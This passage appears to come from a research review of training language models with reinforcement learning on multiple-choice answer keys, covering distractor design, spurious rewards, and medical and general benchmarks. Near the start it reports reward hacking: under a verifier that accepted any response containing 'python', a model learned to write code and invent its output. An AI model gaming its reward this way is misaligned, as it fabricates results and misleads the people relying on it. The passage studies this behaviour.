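Blind guessing resembles this random noise because nothing the model writes beforehand makes a guess more likely to succeed. Elimination is different because the model can gain by learning to do it more often. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both random and learnable verifier errors on arithmetic problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Random errors delayed learning. To test learnable errors, they had the verifier accept any response that contained a certain word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct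 verifier. The model learned to open correct solutions with "Certainly", but "python" led it to write code and invent the output. The researchers attribute these outcomes to how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start of training and how well it goes together with correct answers.

Another of their tests more closely resembles elimination. The verifier accepted wrong answers that were near the right number, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. That left few groups with both accepted and rejected answers to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Weak distractors could have the same effect. Elimination usually goes together with correct answers, so a stall in accuracy seems more likely than a collapse.

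A flawed reward doesn't always make the errors it accepts more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained code models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with a standard set of tests that consistently accepts some wrong programs. For the main model, nearly half of the rewarded programs that failed a stricter set of tests had real bugs. Yet the share of such programs did not grow over 400 steps in any of three model families, and accuracy on new tasks ended only 0.2 points below that of a model trained with the stricter tests. The small models seem to have kept making the mistakes they already made rather than learning to exploit the tests. The derivation above shows which way a flawed reward pushes a model, but whether the effect is noticeable depends on the size of the push and the length of training.

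### Two ways to be right without sound reasoning

Guo and colleagues divide the probability $g$ into two parts. A model with flawed reasoning sometimes guesses at random and sometimes prefers one option for reasons that have nothing to do with solving the problem. They write

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, $n$ is the number of options, and $s$ is the probability that the model's preference falls on the keyed answer despite the flawed reasoning. The preference term covers elimination, since options that look absurd leave the right one as the favourite.

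Suppose a model guesses at random half the time, so $\lambda$ is 0.5, and otherwise follows a preference that matches the keyed answer 60% of the time, so $s$ is 0.6. On a four-option question, $g$ is 0.30 + 0.125 = 0.425. If adding six more options changed only the odds of a random guess, $g$ would fall to 0.35. If the question instead kept four options but had better distractors that lowered $s$ to 0.2, $g$ would fall to 0.225. Guo and colleagues don't estimate $\lambda$ or $s$ for real models, so the formula is mainly useful for distinguishing two remedies, adding options and improving the distractors.

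### Training with two to ten options

To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set 1,413 aside for testing. They made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct separately on each version and tested every trained model on all five. Each cell below gives Llama's accuracy, then Qwen's, in per cent.

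| Training options | Test with 2 | Test with 4 | Test with 6 | Test with 8 | Test with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 / 77.6 | 67.8 / 64.2 | 60.5 / 56.3 | 54.3 / 49.5 | 52.4 / 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 / 72.2 | 70.0 / 65.2 | 63.8 / 58.2 | 57.4 / 51.9 | 56.2 / 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 / 71.2 | 69.6 / 64.4 | 64.1 / 57.5 | 59.2 / 52.7 | 57.9 / 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 / 67.7 | 69.7 / 61.6 | 63.9 / 56.3 | 60.9 / 52.1 | 58.2 / 48.4 |
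| 10 | 77.0 / 68.7 | 69.8 / 63.7 | 63.3 / 57.8 | 60.2 / 53.5 | 58.6 / 50.1 |

Training with ten options did not produce the best model overall, which suggests that lucky guesses were not the main obstacle. Averaged over the five tests, Llama scored 65.5% after training with four options and 65.8% with ten, while Qwen scored 59.2% with four and 58.8% with ten. Llama always did best when training and test had the same number of options, and Qwen did so in three of the five tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the importance of the number of options and that a mismatch between training and testing matters more.

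The mismatch is clearest at the extremes, where Qwen trained with ten options scored 8.9 points lower on two-option questions than Qwen trained with two. Many of the other gaps are under a point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for each score on the 1,413 test questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, Guo and colleagues also report that training with too many options generally does less harm than training with too few, but they note that this depends on the model. In raw points, the claim fits Llama, which lost 3.3 points when trained with ten options and tested with two, and 6.2 when trained with two and tested with ten. Qwen shows the opposite pattern, with losses of 8.9 and 3.4 points.

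Part of the mismatch comes from a preference for certain letters. When Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers of the ten-option test evenly over A to J, the models trained with two options still chose A and B too often, while the models trained with ten options chose the letters almost evenly. A model rewarded only for choosing A or B learns something about the exam's layout that is useless for medicine or law.

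The effect also appeared in the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which scored 62.6% on the ten-option test before training, 62.9% after training with two options and 67.9% after training with ten. On the two-option test, training with two options gave the higher score. Guo and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a fundamental property of language models, but three models of up to 14 billion parameters are limited evidence for such a broad claim. For developers who don't know the format of the eventual test, they suggest training on questions with different numbers of options. An equal mixture averaged 66.0% for Llama, almost the same as the best single number of options, and 58.8% for Qwen, 0.4 points below the best.

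A developer can also add options. Guo and colleagues cut the training questions down to two options and had a model write eight new distractors for each. On the ten-option test, Qwen rose from 46.7% to 50.7% with distractors it had written itself, slightly above its score with the original ten options. Llama rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, still 2.5 points below its score with the original options. Distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, gave almost the same results, so the benefit seems to come from matching the format rather than from the larger model's knowledge. Extra options can also make elimination harder. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) found in *Golden Goose* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to answer three-option problems by elimination, but gave a mix of right and wrong answers on over 70% of problems with nine options.

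### One distractor, weak or strong

Even with the number of options fixed at two, and the chance of a blind guess at 50%, the choice of distractor makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues measured the strength of each distractor by letting a model answer the ten-option question eight times:

$$\text{strength of a distractor} = \frac{\text{number of times the model chose it}}{\text{number of wrong answers}}$$

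If the model got the patient question wrong three times, choosing ceftriaxone twice and ciprofloxacin once, ceftriaxone would have a strength of 2/3, ciprofloxacin 1/3, and the other distractors zero. There are nine distractors and the model makes only eight attempts, so the weakest distractor is always one it never chose.

They then kept a single distractor for each question, trained on the resulting two-option questions and tested on questions with ten options.

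| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1% | 46.4% |

Training with weak distractors instead of random ones lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 6.8. The strongest distractors beat random ones by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, so the experiment shows the harm of weak distractors much more clearly than the benefit of the strongest. It also gives limited support to the idea that a model learns most from distractors that mislead it. Distractors that misled DeepSeek-V3.1, a far stronger model, worked slightly worse than random ones, but Qwen scored 46.9% with distractors that misled Llama, the same as with those that misled Qwen itself.

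The course of training suggests why weak distractors do harm. The share of questions that the model answered correctly in every rollout rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was skipping detailed reasoning. The experiment cannot rule out that the model simply ran out of useful questions, since questions it always answers correctly no longer train it. Egashira and colleagues saw training stall in a similar way on arithmetic.

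### How often unsound reasoning earns reward

Guo and colleagues also measured spurious rewards directly. They had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge whether the answer and the reasoning in each sampled response were correct, and people then checked its judgments. They pooled responses from Llama and Qwen in the results.

| Change to the options | Questions | Pairs of responses | Spurious rewards before | Spurious rewards after |
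|---|---|---|---|---|
| From two options to ten | MMLU-Pro | 400 | 24.1% | 9.5% |
| From the original distractors to improved ones | MedQA | 200 | 26.0% | 11.0% |

Both drops are well outside sampling error, but they still leave about one response in ten earning reward for unsound reasoning. Blind guessing alone can't explain the figures. If every spurious reward on the two-option questions came from random guessing, 48.2% of responses must have contained unsound reasoning. With ten options, guessing would make a tenth of those correct, or 4.8% of all responses, but the measured rate is twice that. Unless longer lists of options made the reasoning itself worse, about half of the remaining spurious rewards came from some preference for the right answer.

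The MedQA figures support the same conclusion. With four options, blind guessing could produce a rate of 25% only if every response used unsound reasoning, which is unlikely for models that get around half of these questions right. If 60% of responses used unsound reasoning, for example, those responses must have reached the keyed answer 43% of the time with the original distractors and 18% of the time, which is below chance, with the improved ones. Good distractors can therefore lead flawed reasoning to a specific wrong answer, which earns no reward, as well as make lucky answers less likely.

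### Building stronger distractors step by step

The improved distractors came from a procedure that Guo and colleagues call Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which changes only a question's wrong options. For a MedQA question with four options, it works as follows.

1. The model that is due for training answers the original question several times, giving only a letter. The program keeps each distractor that the model chose at least once.
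2. If fewer than three distractors remain, a second model writes enough new ones to fill the gaps. This is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by default.
3. A language model compares each new distractor with the correct answer and rejects it if the two mean the same thing.
4. The model due for training answers the question with the new options, and the program keeps the new distractors that attracted at least one wrong answer.
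5. Once there are three effective distractors, the program tries to replace the weakest. It accepts a new candidate only if the candidate has a higher strength.
6. After seven rounds, the program picks the version with the most effective distractors. Among equals, it takes the one that the model answered correctly least often, and it fills any remaining gaps with original distractors.

For about 10,000 questions, the whole procedure took roughly an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. Most new effective distractors appeared in the early rounds. Rewriting all three distractors at once, without measuring their strength, gave worse results.

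The comparison in step 3 is necessary because a model writing tempting wrong answers sometimes writes the right one under another name. In 35,000 rounds on 5,000 questions, the comparison caught 652 such candidates, which came from 222 (4.4%) of the questions. Examples include "Vitamin B1" where the key had "Thiamine", and "Temporal arteritis" where it had "Giant cell arteritis". Without the comparison, a model that chose the synonym would lose reward for a correct answer.

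A distractor can also be right without meaning the same as the keyed answer. Fosfomycin, for example, is another accepted treatment for a bladder infection in pregnancy. If the program added fosfomycin to the options for the patient, it would pass the check, which is instructed to reject only options identical in meaning to the keyed answer. A model that is accurate on pharmacology might then choose fosfomycin often, and the procedure would count it as an excellent distractor. Selecting for strength therefore favours second correct answers, and no step tests whether an option with a different meaning is wrong. Guo and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens.

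Their measure of strength is also noisy. The worked example they publish asks which heart murmur to expect in a man who develops low blood pressure five days after treatment for a heart attack. The model answered the original version correctly every time. After two rounds of filling and two of replacement, the procedure ended with three "effective" distractors, the same three the question started with. Either the example lists the wrong starting options, or the model chose those options in one round and not in another. The model also answers these tests without a chain of thought, so it may easily reject the same wrong options when it reasons first.

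### Better options or no options

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on MedQA questions with the improved distractors and compared them with models trained on the original questions. They also tried three ways of removing the options: deleting them from every question, keeping only the questions whose stems make sense alone and deleting their options, and having a model rewrite each question without options. The first two columns of scores show averages across five medical tests. The last two show scores on PubMedQA, the only one of the five that isn't multiple-choice.

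| Training questions | Qwen, average | Llama, average | Qwen, PubMedQA | Llama, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% | 69.5% | 78.0% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Options removed from all questions | 40.8% | 50.5% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Rewritten without options | 40.4% | 50.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
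| Improved distractors (IDC) | 42.6% | 51.9% | 74.0% | 77.6% |

The headline gains, 3.2 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Llama, are relative to the untrained models, and part of them comes from ordinary training on the original questions. Compared with that training, the better distractors add 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Compared with the best version without options, they add 1.7 and 1.0.

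Even these smaller gains may partly reflect the format of the tests. Four of the five are multiple-choice, and the models trained with options had practised that format. When IDC came last on PubMedQA with Llama, Guo and colleagues attributed the result to format, since the models trained without options had practised giving short answers. By the same reasoning, IDC has an advantage on the other four tests. PubMedQA is also a weak test of open-ended answering, because its answers are only "yes", "no" or "maybe". The comparison shows that IDC prepares models better for medical multiple-choice exams, but not which method would help a model more with a doctor's question that comes without answer options.

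Llama's results also count against ordinary multiple-choice training. All three versions without options beat it on average, by 1.0 to 1.5 points, mostly on multiple-choice tests, where the unfamiliar format put them at a disadvantage. On MedQA, Llama scored 62.1% after training on the original questions and 65.2% after training on them with the options removed. One would expect these results if guessing and elimination had weakened the reward. Qwen, however, did as well or slightly better after training on the original questions than on the versions without options.

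The evidence that the gains are repeatable is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues ran the comparison three times with different random seeds and report averages of 39.3% for ordinary training and 42.6% for IDC on Qwen, and 48.6% and 51.8% on Llama. But on each test, the scores for ordinary training almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main results. The column may be mislabelled, in which case the repeated runs confirm only the gain over no training, not the gain over ordinary training. The standard deviation of the average score between runs was only about 0.24 points, so a true difference of 1.7 points would still stand out.

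Further experiments produced gains of a similar size. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 53.9% on the medical tests after ordinary training and 55.1% after training with improved distractors it had written itself. On the law questions in MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 61.7% before this training, 68.3% after ordinary training and 71.1% with IDC, averaged over three runs. The law test had only about 100 questions, so the gain from IDC over ordinary training amounts to about three more correct answers.

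A developer doesn't need a stronger model to write the distractors. Llama averaged 52.5% with its own distractors and 51.9% with those of each of the four larger models, and Qwen came within 0.3 points of its best result using its own. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's own distractors lie closer to the boundary between what it gets right and what it confuses. Not needing a stronger model makes the method easier to apply to other exams, but the model that selects the plausible wrong answers then has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model being trained.

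## What training on answer keys has improved

An answer key rewards some guessing and elimination along with sound reasoning, but models trained on ordinary exam questions have made large gains. The best-known example is a medical model that improved by more than ten points on average. It is less certain how much of such a gain comes from the expert questions, because training on cheaper questions or mathematics can produce much of it.

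### Medical exams

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained a medical model called AlphaMed on only exam questions and their answer keys. They started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose model. The 19,178 training questions comprised MedQA's full training set and about 9,000 questions from MedMCQA, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. A response earned 1 if it ended with the right letter in the required format and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 300 steps, each with 64 questions and eight sampled responses per question, so each question was used about once.

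Most medical models at the time learned from chains of thought from a stronger model. HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, was trained on reasoning from GPT-4o and then by reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. The table compares the scores, in per cent, of AlphaMed, HuatuoGPT-o1 and the untrained Llama models. MedXpertQA is a set of specialist-level questions with ten options each.

| Test | Llama 8B | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | AlphaMed 8B | Llama 70B | HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | AlphaMed 70B |
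|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 58.7 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical part | 42.7 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 66.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Average | 50.8 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 72.2 |

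AlphaMed did best on every test at both sizes, without any worked examples. Its gains carried over to exams by other authors. The 8-billion-parameter model gained an average of 12.9 points on MedQA and MedMCQA, which supplied its training questions, and 9.5 points on the other four tests. If it had only learned the habits of two groups of question writers, its gain on the other four should have been much smaller. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result for their 3-billion-parameter Med-RLVR model, which outperformed supervised finetuning on questions from a different exam.

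Part of AlphaMed's gain may come from getting the model to reason before it answers. Liu and colleagues found that prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a chain of thought, without any training, raised its score by 10 points on the medical part of GPQA and by 2.6 points on average. They do not mark the untrained Llama models in their results table as having received that prompt, so training itself may have added a few points less than the table suggests.

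All six tests also have fixed answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may not capture real clinical reasoning.

### Most of the gain came from 1,200 questions

Before the main run, Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on much smaller sets of questions. Each set had equal numbers of questions from six difficulty levels, based on how many of five attempts the model got right before training. The table shows the average score over the same six tests.

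| Source of the training questions | 1,200 questions | 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, from US licensing exams | 59.0% | 59.9% |
| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| PubMedQA, made automatically from research abstracts | 55.7% | 55.6% |

The untrained model averaged 50.8%. Training on the first 1,200 MedQA questions raised the average by 8.2 points to 59.0%, and the other 18,000 or so questions in the final set added only 2.4 points, bringing the final model to 61.4%.

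The PubMedQA row helps separate the value of expert questions from the value of training in general. A program, rather than an expert, turned research abstracts into yes-or-no questions and chose the answers by looking for signs of negation. Training on 1,200 of these questions still raised the average by 4.9 points. MedQA's questions added another 3.3 points, which is a better estimate of what expert writing contributed. That estimate may still be too high, because MedQA questions also have more options, so random guesses earn reward less often.

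Liu and colleagues think the three sources rank as they do because their questions differ in how informative they are, and suggest question length as a rough measure of this. The model trained on PubMedQA earned high rewards from the start and levelled off after about 20 steps, as fewer groups contained both right and wrong answers. When trained on the MedQA and MedMCQA sets, the model kept improving throughout.

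Training on easy questions alone produced some of the gains. A model trained only on questions that Llama already got right in all five attempts beat HuatuoGPT-o1 8B on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six tests. Harder questions improved that score further, but a model trained only on hard questions did worse on the other tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that if a model can reach high scores without training on difficult cases, the tests may not measure genuine reasoning.

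Other teams have not always seen gains of this size. When Guo and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on the original MedQA questions, it gained 0.9 points on average. It scored 62.1% on MedQA, compared with 76.2% for AlphaMed. The two teams used different training settings and partly different tests, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

### Later medical comparisons

How a test is run can affect a model's score more than training does. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that published results are hard to compare because researchers use different prompts and different programs to read the answers. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B scored 72.6% on MedQA in Liu and colleagues' comparison but 24.2% in a later one by Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (*G3PO*, 2026). The lower score is about what guessing among four options would give. But the model scored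 73.9% on biology questions in the same comparison, so misread or badly formatted answers are a more likely explanation than a lack of medical knowledge.

Pronesti and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of AlphaMed. It averaged 61.5% on four medical and biological tests, only 1.5 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size. That gap does not measure the effect of AlphaMed's training, because its name, AlphaMed-7B-base-RL, suggests that it started from a model without instruction training.

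Their own training run gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions, and its average score rose from 60.0% to 62.7%. It improved most on MedQA, by 4.6 points, and least on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, by 1.1. Each score averages 32 sampled answers per question, so random variation between answers should have little effect. For a model that already reasons and formats its answers well, a gain of two or three points may be more realistic.

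There is little evidence that these gains help when a patient or doctor asks an open-ended question. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports results on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that an AI judge marks against written criteria. AlphaMed-7B scored 0 overall, but so did HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and another medical model, m1-7B, which had both learned from written reasoning, so the failure is not specific to answer-key training. Pronesti and colleagues gave their trained model 2,242 open-ended medical questions, and it earned 45.4% of the available marks. They did not report a score for the model before training, so the result doesn't show whether training on exam questions helped.

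### Expert judgments of clinical trials

An answer key can also come from experts' professional work. When medical researchers combine the results of many trials in a systematic review, they judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its results. They label this risk of bias low, high or unclear. Pronesti and colleagues used these labels as an answer key to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to predict them.

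| Source of the expert labels | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest, from reviews by the Cochrane research network | 32.9% | 70.4% | 37.5 |
| RoBBR, other Cochrane reviews | 35.8% | 57.8% | 22.0 |
| RoBBR, reviews from outside Cochrane | 36.4% | 45.0% | 8.6 |

The untrained model did about as well as blind guessing among three labels, so it had a lot of room to improve. Its gain from training is some of the best evidence that answer keys can improve a model's performance on a real professional task. The gain was much smaller on reviews from outside Cochrane, presumably because the model had partly learned how Cochrane's reviewers judge trials. Some of the improvement could also come from learning which label is most common. The comparison does not include a score for always choosing that label, which would show how much.

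### When exam questions alone lowered the scores

Training on multiple-choice questions can also make a model worse. For *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each of six data sources for 250 steps, and then on several mixtures. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Language models wrote the "synthetic questions", which are multiple-choice, and most of the answer keys for these came from a majority vote among DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The best mixture contained two parts general questions to one part mathematics. AGIEval is a collection of human exams, and AMC23 contains problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition.

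| Test | Untrained | MMLU training split only | Synthetic questions only | Mathematics mixture only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.2 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.0 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.8 | 32.8 | 30.8 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| AGIEval | 48.6 | 47.7 | 52.1 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4 | 27.7 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| MATH-500 | 48.3 | 22.0 | 54.2 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
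| AMC23 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| Average | 44.75 | 34.78 | 45.65 | 57.82 | 58.12 |

Training on the MMLU split alone lowered the average by 10 points, but nearly nine tenths of that loss came from the two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, the average fell by only 1.7 points. AMC23 has 40 problems but counts for a seventh of the average. The trained model solved 2 of them instead of 16, and those 14 problems account for half of the overall drop.

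The model may have lost its ability to do mathematics, or it may have stopped giving answers in a form that the marking program could read. During training, the right answer was always one of the listed options, but MATH-500 requires the model to write a number or an expression. Akter and colleagues do not report how many answers were unreadable, so the evidence is indirect.

A run in the opposite direction suggests that formatting can matter. After training only on synthetic mathematics problems, which have no options, the model scored 18.7% on GPQA Diamond. It got 37 of 198 questions right, about 12 fewer than expected from blind guessing. Some responses probably didn't contain a valid letter, although strong distractors can also push a score below chance. A model trained only on multiple-choice questions could likewise have trouble formatting its answers to mathematics problems.

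Formatting can't be the whole explanation. The model trained only on synthetic multiple-choice questions improved on MATH-500, so practising with options does not always harm mathematical answers. The MMLU-trained model also lost 6.5 points on MMLU-Pro, where it only had to give a letter. Most of the MMLU training split is reading comprehension, with the answer in a passage, so the model may have learned to look for an answer instead of working one out. Re-marking the saved responses with a more lenient program would show how much of the loss was due to formatting.

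### What the mixture added to mathematics

The best mixture raised the average from 44.75% to 58.12%. Training on mathematics alone, with no multiple-choice questions, raised it to 57.82%. Mathematics alone gained 9.3 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 12.8 for the best mixture. Most of the improvement on exam questions therefore came from learning to solve mathematics problems or from reinforcement learning itself. Some Qwen models have improved when trained with uninformative rewards, so a gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the answer key.

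Training on the mixture gave scores 1.6 points higher on the five general tests, and 3.0 points lower on the two mathematics tests, than training on mathematics alone. The advantage on general tests seems real, because it appeared in two other comparisons. It was 2.7 points when Akter and colleagues sampled several answers to each question instead of always taking the most likely one, and 1.9 points when they trained Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. After training on the mixture, Qwen's correct answers also used 28% fewer tokens on average than after training on mathematics alone, but its solutions were still longer for mathematics than for general questions.

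Law benefited more than most subjects. The model trained on the mixture got about 21% more law questions right on MMLU-Pro than the model trained on mathematics, and about 13% more on AGIEval. Both figures are relative increases. Like the gain in law that Guo and colleagues measured, this improvement did not come from training on legal exams alone.

The approach also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose average score rose from 54.3% to 65.8% with the same mixture. The average reached 68.0% when Akter and colleagues trained it only on the questions from that mixture that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen had answered incorrectly. Half of that extra gain came from solving three more problems on AMC23, but the filtered mixture did at least slightly better on all seven tests.

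### Changing the question and answer formats

Akter and colleagues also tested whether the answer options were useful in training. They took a mixture of multiple-choice and open-ended questions and removed the options from the multiple-choice ones. The model's average score rose from 55.66% to 56.87%. They suggest that the model could no longer earn reward by guessing and had to reason instead.

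| Test | Mixed formats | All open-ended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.2 | 74.6 | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.8 | 54.4 | −0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.1 | 39.1 | +1.0 |
| AGIEval | 60.0 | 59.3 | −0.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.5 | 29.2 | +2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0 | 76.6 | −0.4 |
| AMC23 | 60.0 | 65.0 | +5.0 |

The open-ended version scored higher on only four of the seven tests, and solving two more problems on AMC23 accounted for more than half of its average gain. Without AMC23, the gain is 0.6 points. The most convincing improvement is on SuperGPQA, which has over 26,000 questions. That test is multiple-choice, so the model did better on it despite training without options. The comparison also changed more than the format, because Akter and colleagues dropped questions that made no sense without their options, and open-ended questions whose answers were longer than ten words.

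Asking for the letter alone produced a more consistent gain of 1.20 points, appearing on every test except AMC23. A verifier that tolerated small differences in wording might produce the same gain. Akter and colleagues' main result for training on general questions alone comes from a model that had to write out the option's text, and asking for only the letter narrows the gap to mathematics-only training from 4.5 points to 3.3.

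### Turning ordinary text into multiple-choice questions

Exam questions are expensive, so Lu and colleagues developed Golden Goose, a method for making multiple-choice questions from text that has no answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5 finds an important step in an explanation and hides it. The hidden step becomes the correct option, and GPT-5 writes plausible but wrong alternatives in a similar style. The model being trained sees the rest of the text and chooses the option that fits the gap.

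In one example, a chemistry textbook explains why a copper sulphate solution turns dark blue and forms a solid when a student adds ammonia. GPT-5 hid the equation in which ammonia reacts with water to form ammonium and hydroxide ions. In one of the wrong options, ammonia loses a hydrogen ion instead of gaining one. To choose correctly, the model has to use the next equation in the explanation, in which hydroxide ions react.

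Lu and colleagues used this method to make more than 700,000 questions from mathematics forums, programming problems and science textbooks. The source material includes proofs and long explanations, which a simple program cannot mark. People wrote much of this material, but no expert wrote the distractors, so the results are stronger evidence for multiple choice as a training format than for the value of expert exams.

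The questions helped models that had stopped improving on existing data. Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 333 steps on an established collection of verifiable problems. They then either continued with the same data or added the new questions.

| Tests | Untrained | After 333 steps | 156 more steps, same data | 270 more steps, new questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, six tests | 68.2% | 71.7% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
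| Programming, six tests | 42.6% | 53.5% | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.3% | 64.4% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Following instructions | 72.4% | 76.1% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Logic puzzles | 34.0% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 81.3% |

Only GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice. On the mathematics and programming tests, the model has to produce an answer or program, so the gains there can't come from practice at choosing letters. This is the strongest evidence that multiple-choice training can improve performance on questions without options. The two continued runs differ in length, but the model trained with the new questions was also ahead throughout a separate comparison of 200 steps each. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained for over 20,000 hours of processor time gained 2.7 points in mathematics, 2.1 in programming and 3.5 in science with the new questions, compared with 0.6, 1.0 and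 0.1 with the old data.

These experiments compare new questions with old ones from which the model had already learned most of what it could, so they do not show whether multiple choice is the best way to use the new texts. Lu and colleagues also tried an open-ended version, in which the model wrote the missing step and another model judged it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 83% of those problems, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. A clearer task might have prevented this failure to follow instructions.

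Golden Goose also produced 180,000 cybersecurity questions from web pages. After 100 training steps on them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on three cybersecurity tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from a multiple-choice test about cyber threats, where the score rose by 10.4 points, compared with 2.3 and 0.7 on the other two. This gain is weaker evidence of transfer than the mathematics results because the multiple-choice test resembles the training format.

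### Why "effective" questions can be pure guesswork

Lu and colleagues call a question effective if its 16 rollouts form a mixed group, with some right and some wrong. By this measure, about 70% of the new questions were effective for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 25% of the older data. But a model that guessed blindly among nine options would also produce mixed results most of the time:

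$$1-\left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^{16}-\left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{16}\approx 0.85$$

If a model understood none of the questions, 85% of them would still count as effective, more than the 70% that Lu and colleagues measured. The count therefore can't distinguish questions the model is learning to solve from questions it doesn't understand. Their model wasn't necessarily guessing, though, because some of the remaining 30% were questions it always got right.

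A higher threshold, counting only questions with 5 to 15 correct answers, would be more informative because it would exclude nearly all pure guesswork. A blind guesser picks the right option in fewer than two of 16 attempts on average and gets five or more right on only 2.6% of questions. The higher threshold would also exclude some hard questions that the model occasionally solves, which may be the most useful for training. The improvement on tests without options is better evidence for Golden Goose because it doesn't depend on this count.

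### Learning to write by choosing between responses

Multiple-choice training can also be used for tasks with no single right answer, such as creative writing. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Its method, VMR-RLVR, shows the model both responses in random order and rewards it for choosing the preferred one. This answer key records preferences, so it is less certain than one that records the right antibiotic for a patient.

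They then tested how well the model wrote its own responses, and compared it with models trained in the usual way, where a learned reward model scores each response. The table shows averages over seven tests of conversation, writing and following instructions.

| Model | Untrained | Learned reward model | VMR-RLVR | Advantage of VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | 3.29 |
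| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | 0.50 |

The advantage was much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one of the three without earlier training in long reasoning. Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already reasons well. For the first model, nearly half of the 3.29 points came from one test, AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge. The advantage was about 1.3 points on each of the two instruction-following tests.

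When the model trained only on choosing between responses, its own responses became very short. To prevent this, the researchers added a small amount of ordinary training with the learned reward model, using 5% of a set of prompts and a weight of 0.1. The results therefore reflect both methods. Direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains directly on the same preference pairs, reached only 33.77, so the preference data alone does not explain the gain. Practice at judging responses seems to have helped the model write better ones, as long as it also got some practice at writing.

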